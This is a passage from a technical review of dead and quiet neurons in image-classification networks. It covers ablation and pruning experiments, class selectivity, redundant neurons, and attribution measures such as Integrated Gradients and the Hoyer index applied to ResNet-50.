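Selectivity and noise are compatible explanations, and both predict the effect of batch size. In Mehta and colleagues' account, the regulariser removes neurons that get too little gradient, whereas in Dufort-Labbé and colleagues' account it moves neurons closer to the boundary, where noise can kill them. Only the selectivity hypothesis gives much indication of which layers should be affected, and Dufort-Labbé and colleagues' evidence for noise concerns total counts of dead neurons.

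### Fixed and reshuffled labels

Sokar and colleagues varied the labels rather than the optimiser. They trained a small network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs. The network had three convolutional layers of 32, 64 and 64 neurons and a fully connected layer of 128. They kept the correct labels throughout in one version and shuffled the labels every 20 epochs in the other. They ran each version three times and counted the dead neurons (those dormant at $\tau = 0$).

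Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant neurons fell during training when the labels stayed fixed, but rose when the labels were reshuffled, with a jump at each change. The downward push that Nakatsuka and Kubo describe at a task switch would produce such jumps, though Sokar and colleagues did not test that mechanism.

Shuffling may also make the labels arbitrary, so the second network could have had a harder task as well as a changing one. Sokar and colleagues trained game-playing networks on random targets that stayed fixed, and the number of dormant neurons fell. This suggests that arbitrary targets alone are not enough to make neurons go dormant.

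The decline with fixed labels seems to contradict Dufort-Labbé and colleagues, whose ResNet-18 accumulated dead neurons on the same dataset with fixed labels. But Sokar and colleagues used SGD, a much smaller network and a learning rate of 0.01, and they list no regularisation. All of these choices helped neurons survive in the experiments above. Their result shows only that the number of dead neurons can fall with fixed labels. The count covers the whole network, so it does not show which layers the dead neurons were in.

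The location of dormant neurons also varies in game-playing agents. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) found them concentrated in the first residual blocks of a standard network, whereas Norton reports that Sokar and Castro found a large share in the fully connected layer after the convolutional ones.

### Silence for whole classes late in training

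Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto tracked how many neurons in their six-layer networks were silent on every training image of a given class as training progressed. They trained for 300 epochs using SGD with a weight decay of 0.00001 and a squared-error loss, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the average number of such neurons in the last hidden layer. The middle column shows an intermediate checkpoint that the paper labels 90%.

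| Dataset | Before training | Intermediate checkpoint | End of training | Silent for some classes but not all, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 781 (19%) | 570 (14%) | 1,058 (26%) | 2,446 (60%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 857 (21%) | 412 (10%) | 1,207 (29%) | 3,230 (79%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 569 (14%) | 124 (3%) | 998 (24%) | 2,082 (51%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 819 (20%) | 227 (6%) | 2,278 (56%) | 4,095 (100%) |

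On all four datasets, the share of dormant neurons fell and then rose above its starting level. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 14% before training to 3% at the intermediate checkpoint, then rose to 24%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 20% to 6%, then rose to 56%. The paper's text gives both rises as starting from the pre-training figures, which understates the late increase.

Almost none of the CIFAR-100 neurons are silent for every class, but the share could be higher on CIFAR-10. Adding up the number of silent neurons for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes gives 9,980, counting a neuron once for each class it is silent for. Each of the 2,082 class-selective neurons is silent for at least one class, so at most about 790 neurons, or 19% of the layer, could be silent for all ten.

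Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto suggest a link with neural collapse, in which the last layer's activations for all images of a class converge to the class average late in training. ReLU activations cannot be negative, so one way for the class averages to move apart is for different classes to activate different neurons, which would leave each neuron inactive for some classes. They did not vary the weight decay, activation function or loss function, and they call their evidence correlational.

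The result fits the first part of the selectivity hypothesis, that training can make late neurons selective. It also shows that selective neurons need not die, since almost every neuron in the CIFAR-100 networks survived while being silent for some classes. SGD with such weak regularisation left no dead neurons in Mehta and colleagues' networks.

In Mehta and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on CIFAR-100 had fewer dead neurons than those trained on CIFAR-10, even though a larger share of neurons are silent for particular classes on CIFAR-100. These findings are compatible because, with 100 classes, a neuron can be silent for most of them and still be needed for the rest.

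### Whether any layer profile holds across recipes

The distribution of dead neurons across layers varies among these training recipes. The most consistent pattern is that networks trained on small images with Adam and L2 regularization lose the most neurons in their last convolutional layers. Mehta and colleagues found this in the seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and more strongly in VGG-16. In VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 40, 71% of neurons died in the sixth convolutional layer, 95% in the eighth and 99% in the thirteenth. Batch sizes of 80 and 160 gave nearly the same percentages in those layers.

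The share of neurons that die near the input is much less stable. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the first layer lost 64% of its neurons with a batch size of 40 and none with 80 or 160. On CIFAR-100, it lost 49%, 1% and 58% at those three batch sizes. In the seven-layer network, the first layer lost many neurons in every listed Adam and SGD profile, but the VGG-16 and AMSGrad results show that this is not a general rule.

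Even the number of neurons that die in late layers depends on the training recipe. Almost no neurons died in C6 under SGD with strong L2, or under Adam with light weight decay on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the seven-layer network had hardly any dead neurons, too few to show a pattern across layers. VGG-16's rising share of zeros on ImageNet is a different pattern, since Hu and colleagues' counts show that at most 5% of that network's neurons are dead.

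## Removal experiments on whether quiet neurons matter

Zeroing the fully dead filters in Mehta and colleagues' networks usually left the test error unchanged. But most quiet neurons in VGG-16 are not dead, so researchers have to interfere with them to find out whether the classifier depends on their occasional activations.

### Zeroing, averaging, noise and retraining

Ablating neuron $i$ in the last hidden layer by fixing its activation at a constant $k$ changes the logit for class $c$ on image $x$ by

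$$w_{c,i}\,\big(k - a_i(x)\big).$$

Ablation to zero sets $k = 0$, which removes the neuron's whole contribution. Ablation to the mean sets $k$ to the neuron's average activation, which removes only the variation between images. If a neuron with an outgoing weight of 1 outputs 4 on one image in 100 and zero on the rest, zeroing it lowers the logit by 4 on that 1% of images and changes nothing elsewhere. Fixing it at its mean of 0.04 lowers the logit by 3.96 on the same images and raises it by 0.04 on the others, so the two methods give nearly the same result. The results differ for a neuron with the same weight that outputs 3 on every image. Zeroing it lowers the logit by 3 each time, while fixing it at its mean changes nothing.

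Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, compared zeroing channels with fixing them at their means, ablating more and more channels in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Fixing channels at their means did more damage. This is surprising because the mean is usually closer to what the channel would have output. One possible reason is that zeroing a random half of a layer roughly halves every logit, which preserves their order. Using means halves only the part of each logit that varies with the image and leaves the constant part unchanged.

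A third method adds random noise to a neuron's activation. This measures how sensitive later layers are to the neuron, but for a silent neuron, that sensitivity doesn't show whether the network needs it. The fourth method, pruning with retraining, deletes neurons and then trains the rest of the network. It tests whether the remaining neurons can learn to compensate, so the network can recover fully even if the deleted neurons mattered a great deal before.

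### Trimming VGG-16

Hu and colleagues trimmed a layer by deleting the neurons whose APoZ was more than one standard deviation above the layer's average, or roughly 16% of the layer if the values follow a bell curve. They then retrained the network from its existing weights. The table shows the first round of each experiment on ImageNet. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring ones.

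| Layers trimmed | Top-5 accuracy after removal | Top-5 accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| CONV5-3 and FC6 | 85.9% | 90.3% |
| All of CONV5, and FC6 | 72.8% | 90.0% |
| All of CONV5, FC6 and FC7 | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| All of CONV4 and CONV5, FC6 and FC7 | 46.7% | 89.6% |

The smallest trim removed 24 channels from CONV5-3 and 619 neurons from FC6, which lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. After retraining, accuracy was almost two points higher than in the original network. Hu and colleagues suggest that a smaller network may overfit less or be easier to optimise.

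Their comparison does not support that conclusion. The untrimmed network has exactly the same accuracy before and after "retraining", so it evidently received none, and extra training alone can produce gains of this size. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, adapted a VGG-16 to recognise 200 bird species. Its accuracy was 72.2%, and further training without pruning raised it to 75%. Further training also raised the accuracy of AlexNet, an older classifier, from 80.1% to 82.9% on flower species.

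On ImageNet, *DSD* (2016) took a public VGG-16 with a top-5 accuracy of 88.7%, removed 30% of its weights, trained it, restored the weights and trained it again. The final network had all its weights and reached 91.3%, higher than any of Hu and colleagues' trimmed versions, so improving VGG-16 did not require permanent removal. Part of the gain may still come from the temporary removal, since ordinary continued training did not match the procedure in residual networks.

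Hu and colleagues' later rounds of trimming also suggest that the improvement came from training. Over six rounds, they removed 24% of the neurons in CONV5-3 and 63% of those in FC6. Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest-scoring class, rose from 68.4% in the original network to 71.2% after the first round. It then fell slightly in every round, to 70.4%, although each network had received more training in total than the one before. Trimming and retraining did not improve LeNet's accuracy, which was already 99.3%.

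The larger trims show that high-APoZ neurons can matter a great deal to the network as it stands. Removing them from eight layers at once nearly halved top-5 accuracy. This is partly because the cutoff is relative to each layer. CONV4-1 has an average APoZ of 65%, so a channel one standard deviation above that may still fire at many positions. Trimming several layers also changes the inputs to the later ones.

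After the two-layer trims, the network regained its original accuracy in fewer than 5,000 training steps of 256 images each, about one pass through ImageNet. The larger trims took more than 10,000 steps. But a smaller network can often reach the same accuracy without inheriting any weights. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018), a pruned VGG-16 reached 93.67% on CIFAR-10 after retraining, and the same small network trained from random weights reached 93.74% or 93.80%, depending on the training schedule. Recovery may therefore show only that the smaller network has enough neurons for the task, and say little about the particular neurons deleted.

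### Quiet channels against random ones

If quiet neurons are dispensable, deleting them should do less harm than deleting the same number at random. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues made this comparison in *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018), using a VGG-16 with 69% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. They deleted a fixed share of channels from every convolutional layer, starting with the last layer and working backward, and retrained the network after each one. The first three columns of results come from retraining on a tenth of the images, and the last column comes from retraining on all of them.

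| Rule for choosing channels | 25% deleted | 50% deleted | 75% deleted | 50% deleted, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest APoZ | 64.7% | 56.4% | 42.2% | 67.1% |
| Random | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% | 67.0% |
| Smallest weights | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% | 67.6% |

Pruning by APoZ worked no better than pruning at random. Mittal and colleagues also measured accuracy after pruning each layer but before retraining. Random pruning was no more harmful then either, except in the first four layers, where pruning by weight size did less damage. They attribute recovery mostly to the network's plasticity, its ability to relearn, rather than to the selection rule.

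The experiment is a harsh test of APoZ because so few neurons in VGG-16 are almost always silent that removing a quarter of every layer deletes many active channels under any rule. The results are evidence against APoZ as a general ranking of neurons, but they provide little evidence about the very quietest ones.

### Damage from removing one channel

Molchanov and colleagues measured each channel's importance by removing it alone and recording the absolute change in the network's training error. They ranked the channels by this change, then used Spearman's correlation to check how well scores that take less computation reproduced the ranking within each layer. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. A positive value for APoZ means that quieter channels tended to change the error less when removed.

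| Network and images | APoZ | Mean activation | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.58 |

The last column is Molchanov and colleagues' own score. For a channel with output $h$ and a network with error $E$, it is

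$$\left|\,h\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial h}\,\right|,$$

with the product averaged over positions before taking the absolute value, and the result then averaged over images. It estimates the effect of setting $h$ to zero by assuming that the error changes in a straight line. It beat both activity measures in every network, as one would expect if importance depends on a neuron's downstream effect as well as its activation.

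A channel's quietness correlated moderately with how little it mattered in the first four networks, but not in the fifth. The first four had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes before being adapted to birds or flowers. A channel that detects wheels will be quiet on pictures of birds and of little use for telling birds apart, which probably accounts for much of the correlation. The fifth network was AlexNet on its original task, where wheel detectors are useful.

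In the bird network, the correlation for APoZ also varied with depth. It was only 0.10 in the fourth convolutional layer but 0.65 in the thirteenth, CONV5-3, so quiet channels within that late layer tended to be less important. Between layers, however, Molchanov and colleagues found that channels in layers just before max pooling tended to matter more than those in other layers. Four of those five layers are the ones where Hu and colleagues' averages jump upwards. The two groups used different images, but it looks as though a layer can have both an unusually large share of zeros and unusually important channels.

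These correlations concern damage immediately after removal, which may not predict how well a network performs after retraining. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) compared activation-times-gradient scores with accuracy after retraining and found that the scores did not predict it in the expected direction.

### Large weights

The size of a neuron's weights may indicate its importance better than its activity does. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (July 2026), Chen, Yin and colleagues use "neurons" to mean single weights. They warn that zeroing one weight is not equivalent to switching off a unit, so the study does not directly test this idea. They trained LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

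Chen and colleagues first compared the largest 10% of weights with the 10% whose individual removal changed accuracy most. The two sets overlapped by slightly more than 25% at best. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by 10%, so a weight's size only weakly predicts its effect on accuracy. One reason could be that a large weight has no effect if the neuron feeding it is silent, but they did not record activations. They also note that removing one weight from a ResNet changes accuracy by little more than noise, which would also lower the overlap.

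Changing many weights at once had much larger effects. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding a small constant to the largest tenth of the weights lowered accuracy by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth. Dividing the weights by a constant lowered accuracy by 79 points for the largest tenth and 3 points for a random tenth. The division result exaggerates the difference, since dividing changes a large weight by more than a small one.

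Finally, Chen and colleagues set one tenth of the weights to zero, held them there and retrained the rest for 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10, both ResNets recovered from losing any tenth except the one with the largest weights, which left them at about 10%, the accuracy of guessing. The researchers then divided that top tenth more finely and traced the lasting damage to a narrow band around the top 0.1%. The abstract reports a much smaller loss from removing the top tenth, 10% to 20% below the original accuracy, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs. The study is evidence that a few large weights are hard to replace, but it does not measure whether any neuron is quiet or whether quiet neurons matter.

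### Average accuracy and single classes

A neuron that responds to only a few classes is silent on most images. Morcos and colleagues tested whether such neurons are especially important. They scored each neuron with a class selectivity index,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average over all other classes. A neuron that fires for one class only scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0. They then zeroed each neuron and recorded the change in the error on test images.

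In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. Most of the negative relationship came from early layers, and later layers showed none. Selectivity rises with depth while the damage from removing a channel falls, which would produce a negative correlation across the whole network even if there were none within any layer. Dead channels push the correlation upwards, because they count as having a selectivity of 0 and removing them does no damage, so they cannot explain the negative result.

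Morcos and colleagues also zeroed neurons cumulatively, in random order, and plotted accuracy against the number removed. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images were more robust to removal than the five that did worst. Dead neurons could make a network look robust in this test, because zeroing them does not affect accuracy. Yet the networks trained without batch normalisation, which had many dead channels, were less robust than those trained with it, so removing their live channels must have reduced accuracy more.

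The MNIST and CIFAR-10 correlations led Morcos and colleagues to suggest that highly selective neurons may even harm a network. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that accuracy averaged over all classes is the wrong measure. Zeroing a ReLU neuron cannot change the network's output for an image on which that neuron is silent. If a neuron fires only for one of 365 equally common classes, removing it can lower overall accuracy by at most 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points, even if the network then gets every image of that class wrong.

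Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scenes in 365 classes, and measured the accuracy of each class after removing one neuron. A neuron in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the neurons in that layer, removal lowered the accuracy of at least one class by over 10 points.

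Some of these drops are large by chance, because the worst of 365 classes will look bad after almost any disturbance. Zhou and colleagues' random-rotation control addresses this. They treated a layer's activations as a list $a$, multiplied it by a random rotation matrix $R$, set one entry of $Ra$ to zero and rotated back. This removes one direction $r$ from the activations, replacing $a$ with

$$a - (r \cdot a)\,r.$$

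A random direction $r$ mixes all the neurons, so removing it takes a little from each. In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, removing a single neuron hurt its worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did, but the difference in overall accuracy was tiny.

They also removed neurons in groups, at each step choosing the neuron whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five neurons lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points on average and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups of the same size had a negligible effect. If they chose the neurons and measured the accuracy loss on the same images, as their description suggests, the true losses would be somewhat smaller. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar contrast between class-specific and random neurons in a sound classifier.

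The two groups' measurements are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective neurons did less damage to overall accuracy. But their claim that selectivity predicts damage to single classes well is too strong. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, puts the magnitude of that correlation at about 0.22 and reports that many selective neurons were unimportant even for single classes. Training also affects how much any one neuron matters. When Zhou and colleagues randomly switched off half the channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer during training, the largest drops in single-class accuracy from removing one channel of that layer became much smaller.

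Unchanged overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a quiet neuron is unimportant. The waterfall neuron's 50-point effect is only 0.14 points when averaged over all classes.

### Adding noise to silent channels in ResNet-34

In *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, Kobayashi and Shouno (2020) looked at the channels leaving the first pooling layer of a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. Thirteen of the 64 channels output zero on every validation image, compared with two in an otherwise similar network without residual connections. Zeroing these channels would have changed nothing, so they made them active instead by adding a random number at every position, drawn from a standard normal distribution with negative values set to zero.

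| Network | Silent channels | Rise in error, noise in all of them | Rise in error, noise in one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 13 | 1.27 | 0.024 |
| Without residual connections | 2 | none | none |

They conclude that the inactive neurons of ResNet-34 affect classification. The experiment shows that later layers respond when noise is added to those channels, but not that the channels contribute anything while silent. The amount of noise was also arbitrary, since a channel that never fires has no normal range to compare it with. Morcos and colleagues ran noise tests too, but they scaled the noise to each neuron's own variance, which would leave a dead neuron unchanged.

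Residual connections may explain the difference between the two networks. In a plain network, a silent channel reaches later layers only through its outgoing weights. Those weights get no gradient from the error, and the weight decay that Kobayashi and Shouno used would shrink them towards zero. A residual connection has no such weights and adds the channel's value directly to the channel with the same number in the next block, which later layers may use for a different feature. Kobayashi and Shouno suspect this kind of channel sharing but did not test it. If they are right, the 13 channels are silent at the start of the network because later blocks use them for other features, and noise added at the start corrupts those features.

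### Removing whole layers from vision transformers

Residual connections also make it possible to delete entire blocks, because the signal can pass along the connection unchanged. In October 2026, Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, ranked blocks by how little they altered the signal. They compared each block's input $X$ and output $Y$ on 512 images and gave the block the score

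$$S = 1 - \cos(X, Y),$$

which is zero if the output points in the same direction as the input. They removed the lowest-scoring blocks first. A low score is not a sign of silence. Every neuron in a block may be firing while their combined output is small beside the signal on the residual connection, or points the same way.

Results varied widely between networks. DINOv2-Giant, which has 40 blocks, kept 98.4% of its 86.5% ImageNet accuracy after losing 10 of them, without retraining. ViT-Base, which has 12 blocks, lost 7 points of accuracy when Viespoli and Nanni removed one. With four removed, its accuracy was 3.3%. DeiT-Base has the same architecture as ViT-Base but was trained differently, and it withstood about twice as many removals. Tolerance to removal therefore depends on how a network was trained as well as on how many layers it has.

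In DINOv2, removing 10 whole blocks reduced accuracy less than removing 10 MLPs, which left 89.5% of the original accuracy, or 10 attention components, which left 83.7%. This is odd because each block contains both an MLP and an attention component. One possible explanation is that each set was ranked separately, so the 10 MLPs may not have come from the 10 removed blocks. Another is that a block's MLP and attention component partly cancel each other, so removing only one leaves the other's effect without that offset.

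Viespoli and Nanni then kept the pruned networks frozen, trained a new output layer for each of 12 other image collections, and found much less damage. ViT-Base without four of its blocks averaged 77.3%, compared with 79.3% for the full network. They also tested random removal on five of the collections. ViT-Base and SwinV2, a relative of Swin-B, lost 7 to 13 points on average when modules were removed at random, but at most 5 when the lowest-scoring modules were removed. For DINOv2, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Almost any moderate selection of its layers could be removed with little loss, so ranking them gave little advantage.

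Some pruned networks were more accurate than the full ones, but as with VGG-16, the baseline explains the most striking case. Removing eight MLPs raised DINOv2's accuracy on a set of 300 tumour images from 41.7% to 85.0%. The full network had assigned every test image to the same class, and its new output layer had trained for only five epochs on 192 images.

### Neurons that back each other up

Most of the importance scores above come from removing one neuron at a time. Suppose that a classifier's margin for the correct class, its lead over the nearest rival, is

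$$a_1 + a_2 - 1,$$

and that both neurons output 2. The margin is 3. Without either one of them it is 1, and the classification is still correct. Without both it is −1, and the classification is wrong. Measured by accuracy, each neuron has an importance of zero on its own, although the network cannot do without the pair.

Morcos and colleagues found signs of such backup in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They trained networks on MNIST with either true or random labels, using dropout rates of 10% to 30%. All the networks withstood the removal of neurons up to the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels deteriorated quickly. Morcos and colleagues suggest that copying information into several neurons can protect a network, but that training with dropout doesn't encourage more copies than the dropout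 rate requires.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) provides a more direct example, from a language model. It examined a group of six neurons involved in choosing "an" before a vowel. Removing any one of the six left the model's predictions almost unchanged, with a divergence of 0.06 to 0.07 from the original probabilities, where 0 means identical. But in another group, which copies text from earlier in the input, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

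Because neurons can back each other up, a neuron's importance also changes as others are removed. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) found that importance scores computed once at the start did clearly worse than scores recomputed after every round of removal. Molchanov and colleagues had earlier found that removing certain channels individually lowered the error, but pruning those channels first gave lower accuracy than starting with the channels whose removal changed the error least in either direction.

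*Frivolous Units* (2019) shows with constructed networks that similar activations are an unreliable sign of backup neurons, since a network can gain removable neurons without gaining similar ones, and the reverse. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes the opposite dependence, in which two neurons carry no information about the class separately but determine it together, for example when a class is correct only if exactly one of them fires. Removing either neuron would break the classification, so removing neurons one at a time would count the same function twice.

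Removing neurons one at a time is especially likely to understate the importance of quiet ones. If 600 neurons each fire on 2% of images, removing one can affect at most 2% of the images. But on an average image 12 of the 600 are active, so removing them all could change the output on nearly every image. Dead neurons are the exception, since zeroing any number of them together does not change the output on the probe set.

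The 4,224 convolutional channels of VGG-16 form $2^{4224}$ possible groups, which is too many to test. Neuron Shapley estimates a neuron's contribution by averaging its effect over a sample of groups.

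## Measurements of how concentrated output contributions are

Unlike removal experiments, contribution measures leave the network intact and divide one score on one image among the neurons of a layer. Contributions are concentrated if a few neurons receive nearly all of the score. They can be concentrated on every image but spread out over the whole data set, because different images may rely on different neurons.

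### Computing a contribution

In the last hidden layer, neuron $i$'s contribution to the logit for class $c$ is its weight times its activation, $w_{c,i}\,a_i$. A neuron in an earlier layer has no single weight to each logit, so the gradient takes the weight's place:

$$C_j = h_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j},$$

where $h_j$ is the neuron's activation and $y$ the output score. In the last hidden layer the gradient is the weight, and the two formulas agree. Molchanov and colleagues' pruning score uses a similar product, but with the gradient of the training error, and it discards the sign. A contribution keeps its sign, because an active neuron can lower a score as well as raise it.

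The gradient only describes small changes around the current image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the product formula gives $x$ a contribution of zero, although the output would drop from 1 to 0 if $x$ were 0.

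Their remedy is Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 1/2, so the contribution is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$. The contributions of all the inputs always sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, the change in output from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

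They applied the method to pixels and other network inputs. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, use it for hidden neurons. One version follows each neuron's activation as the image changes from the baseline to its final form:

$$C_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

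At each step, the method multiplies the change in the neuron's activation by the gradient at that point. The contributions of all the neurons in a layer add up to the change in output, as long as every route from image to output passes through that layer.

This version can assign a nonzero contribution to a silent neuron. Suppose a neuron outputs zero on both the black image and the full image but fires on a partly brightened version in between. The contributions from the rise and fall in its activation don't cancel if the gradient differs between the two. In the last hidden layer they cancel because the gradient of a logit with respect to a neuron is a fixed weight. In earlier layers, a neuron that is dead on the probe set can still have a small contribution.

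Completeness fixes the sum of the neurons' attributions but not how it is divided among them. For example, let the output be $\min(h_1, h_2)$, with both activations zero at the baseline and equal to 1 and 3 on the image. Along a straight line between these points, $h_1$ is always smaller after the baseline, so Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to it. Switching the neurons on one at a time and averaging over both orders gives each of them 1/2. Setting either one to zero lowers the output by 1, so ablation would attribute 1 to each.

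Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the straight-line answer and the average over orders somewhat subjective, though they argued that the straight line has a special status. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give new sets of requirements that single out integrated gradients. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with another path, which also satisfies completeness.

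### The Hoyer index

To compare layers, one needs a single number for how unevenly a list of contributions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ is spread. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, proposed

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \dfrac{\sum_i |c_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}}{\sqrt{n}-1}.$$

The index is 0 when all the contributions have the same size and 1 when only one of them is nonzero. For the contributions (3, 1, 0, 0), the sum is 4 and the root of the summed squares is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. Their ratio is 1.26, so

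$$H = \frac{2 - 1.26}{2 - 1} \approx 0.74.$$

Multiplying every contribution by ten leaves the index unchanged, so it suits layers whose activations differ in size. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) notes this advantage but says the index arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity. The list (30, 1, 1, 1) contains no zeros but scores 0.90, well above the 0.74 for (3, 1, 0, 0). The index also ignores signs, so (3, −1, 0, 0) scores 0.74 too, although its total is 2 instead of 4.

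Middling index values indicate less concentration than they seem to. In a layer of 2,048 channels, the index would be 0.5 if 535 channels contributed equally and the rest contributed nothing. It would be 0.9 with about 29 equal contributors.

### Contributions in ResNet-50

Melander and colleagues used their method, CODEC (contribution decomposition), to compute contributions in blocks throughout ResNet-50 for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The target for each image was the top logit, which is the score of the predicted class, and they approximated the integral with ten steps. They then summed each channel's contributions over all positions to get one number per channel per image, and computed the Hoyer index across channels.

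Contributions were sparser than activations at every layer and grew sparser with depth. Melander and colleagues conclude that only a small subset of channels is functionally relevant to each classification.

The gap in the index between contributions and activations may come partly from their signs. ReLU activations are never negative, so channel totals tend to share a positive baseline, which pulls the index towards 0. Contributions can be positive or negative, and if they followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the index would be about 0.2 even if no channel stood out. A modest gap would therefore not be strong evidence that a few channels dominate.

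Layer width also complicates the depth trend. ResNet-50's blocks output 256 channels in the first stage and 2,048 in the last. If exactly 20 channels shared the score equally at both depths, the index would rise from 0.77 to 0.92 from the added width alone. If 10% of the channels shared it equally instead, the index would fall slightly, from 0.73 to 0.70. The measured rise is therefore good evidence that a smaller share of channels accounts for most of the score in late layers, but the number of those channels may not be smaller.

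Melander and colleagues repeated the measurement using the difference between the logits of the two highest-scoring classes, because a channel that raises every logit equally contributes to the top logit without affecting the classification. In all layers, the contributions were about as sparse as those to the top logit, so such channels cannot account for the result.

Silent channels cannot explain why contributions are more concentrated than activations, because a channel that is silent both on the image and along the path from the baseline to the image has zero activation and zero contribution. The extra concentration must come largely from channels that are active but have little effect on the winning score. Melander and colleagues suggest that this is because a channel may respond to edges or textures all over the picture, when only those on the object matter to the answer.

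They also averaged the contributions over each class and counted how many principal components (independent patterns of variation) were needed to capture 95% of the differences between classes. The number increased with depth and was higher for contributions than for activations. Each image uses a few late channels, and the combination differs between classes.

### Positive and negative effects

A channel can raise the top logit at one position in the image and lower it at another, so Melander and colleagues added up each channel's positive and negative contributions separately. In early layers the sizes of the two totals were highly correlated, so channels with large positive effects also had large negative ones. The correlation weakened steadily through the network, and late channels tended to contribute more with one sign than the other.

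They suggest that early channels need both signs to cancel the strong similarity between neighbouring parts of an image, much as retinal cells respond in opposite ways to a spot and its surroundings. One simpler possibility is that early channels have more positions, so a very active channel tends to accumulate large totals of both signs. In ResNet-50, a channel has 3,136 positions in the first stage and 49 in the last.

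ResNet-50's architecture favours contributions of a single sign in the last block. The network averages each final channel over its positions and multiplies the average by one weight per class. If the baseline activation is zero, every position in a channel then contributes to a class's logit with the sign of that class's weight.

The mixture of signs in early layers is also the main limitation of summing contributions over positions, because opposite signs cancel. A channel that contributes +5 at one position and −4 at another has a total of 1, the same as a channel that contributes +1 at only one position. The total is the right quantity to use when removing a whole channel, but it hides most of the channel's contributions at individual positions. This cancellation may distort the Hoyer index most in the early layers. The supplement's formula differs from the main text by summing over positions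 before separating the signs. That order would leave each channel with only one sign per image, so the correlation analysis must have separated the signs first, as the main text describes.

### Removing channels for one class

Melander and colleagues next looked for groups of channels that contribute together. They trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each image's contributions from a small number of recurring patterns, which they call modes. They used only positive contributions and no class labels. Many modes still tracked particular ImageNet classes, and did so more closely than single channels did. In the middle layers, they also tracked classes more closely than modes built from activations did.

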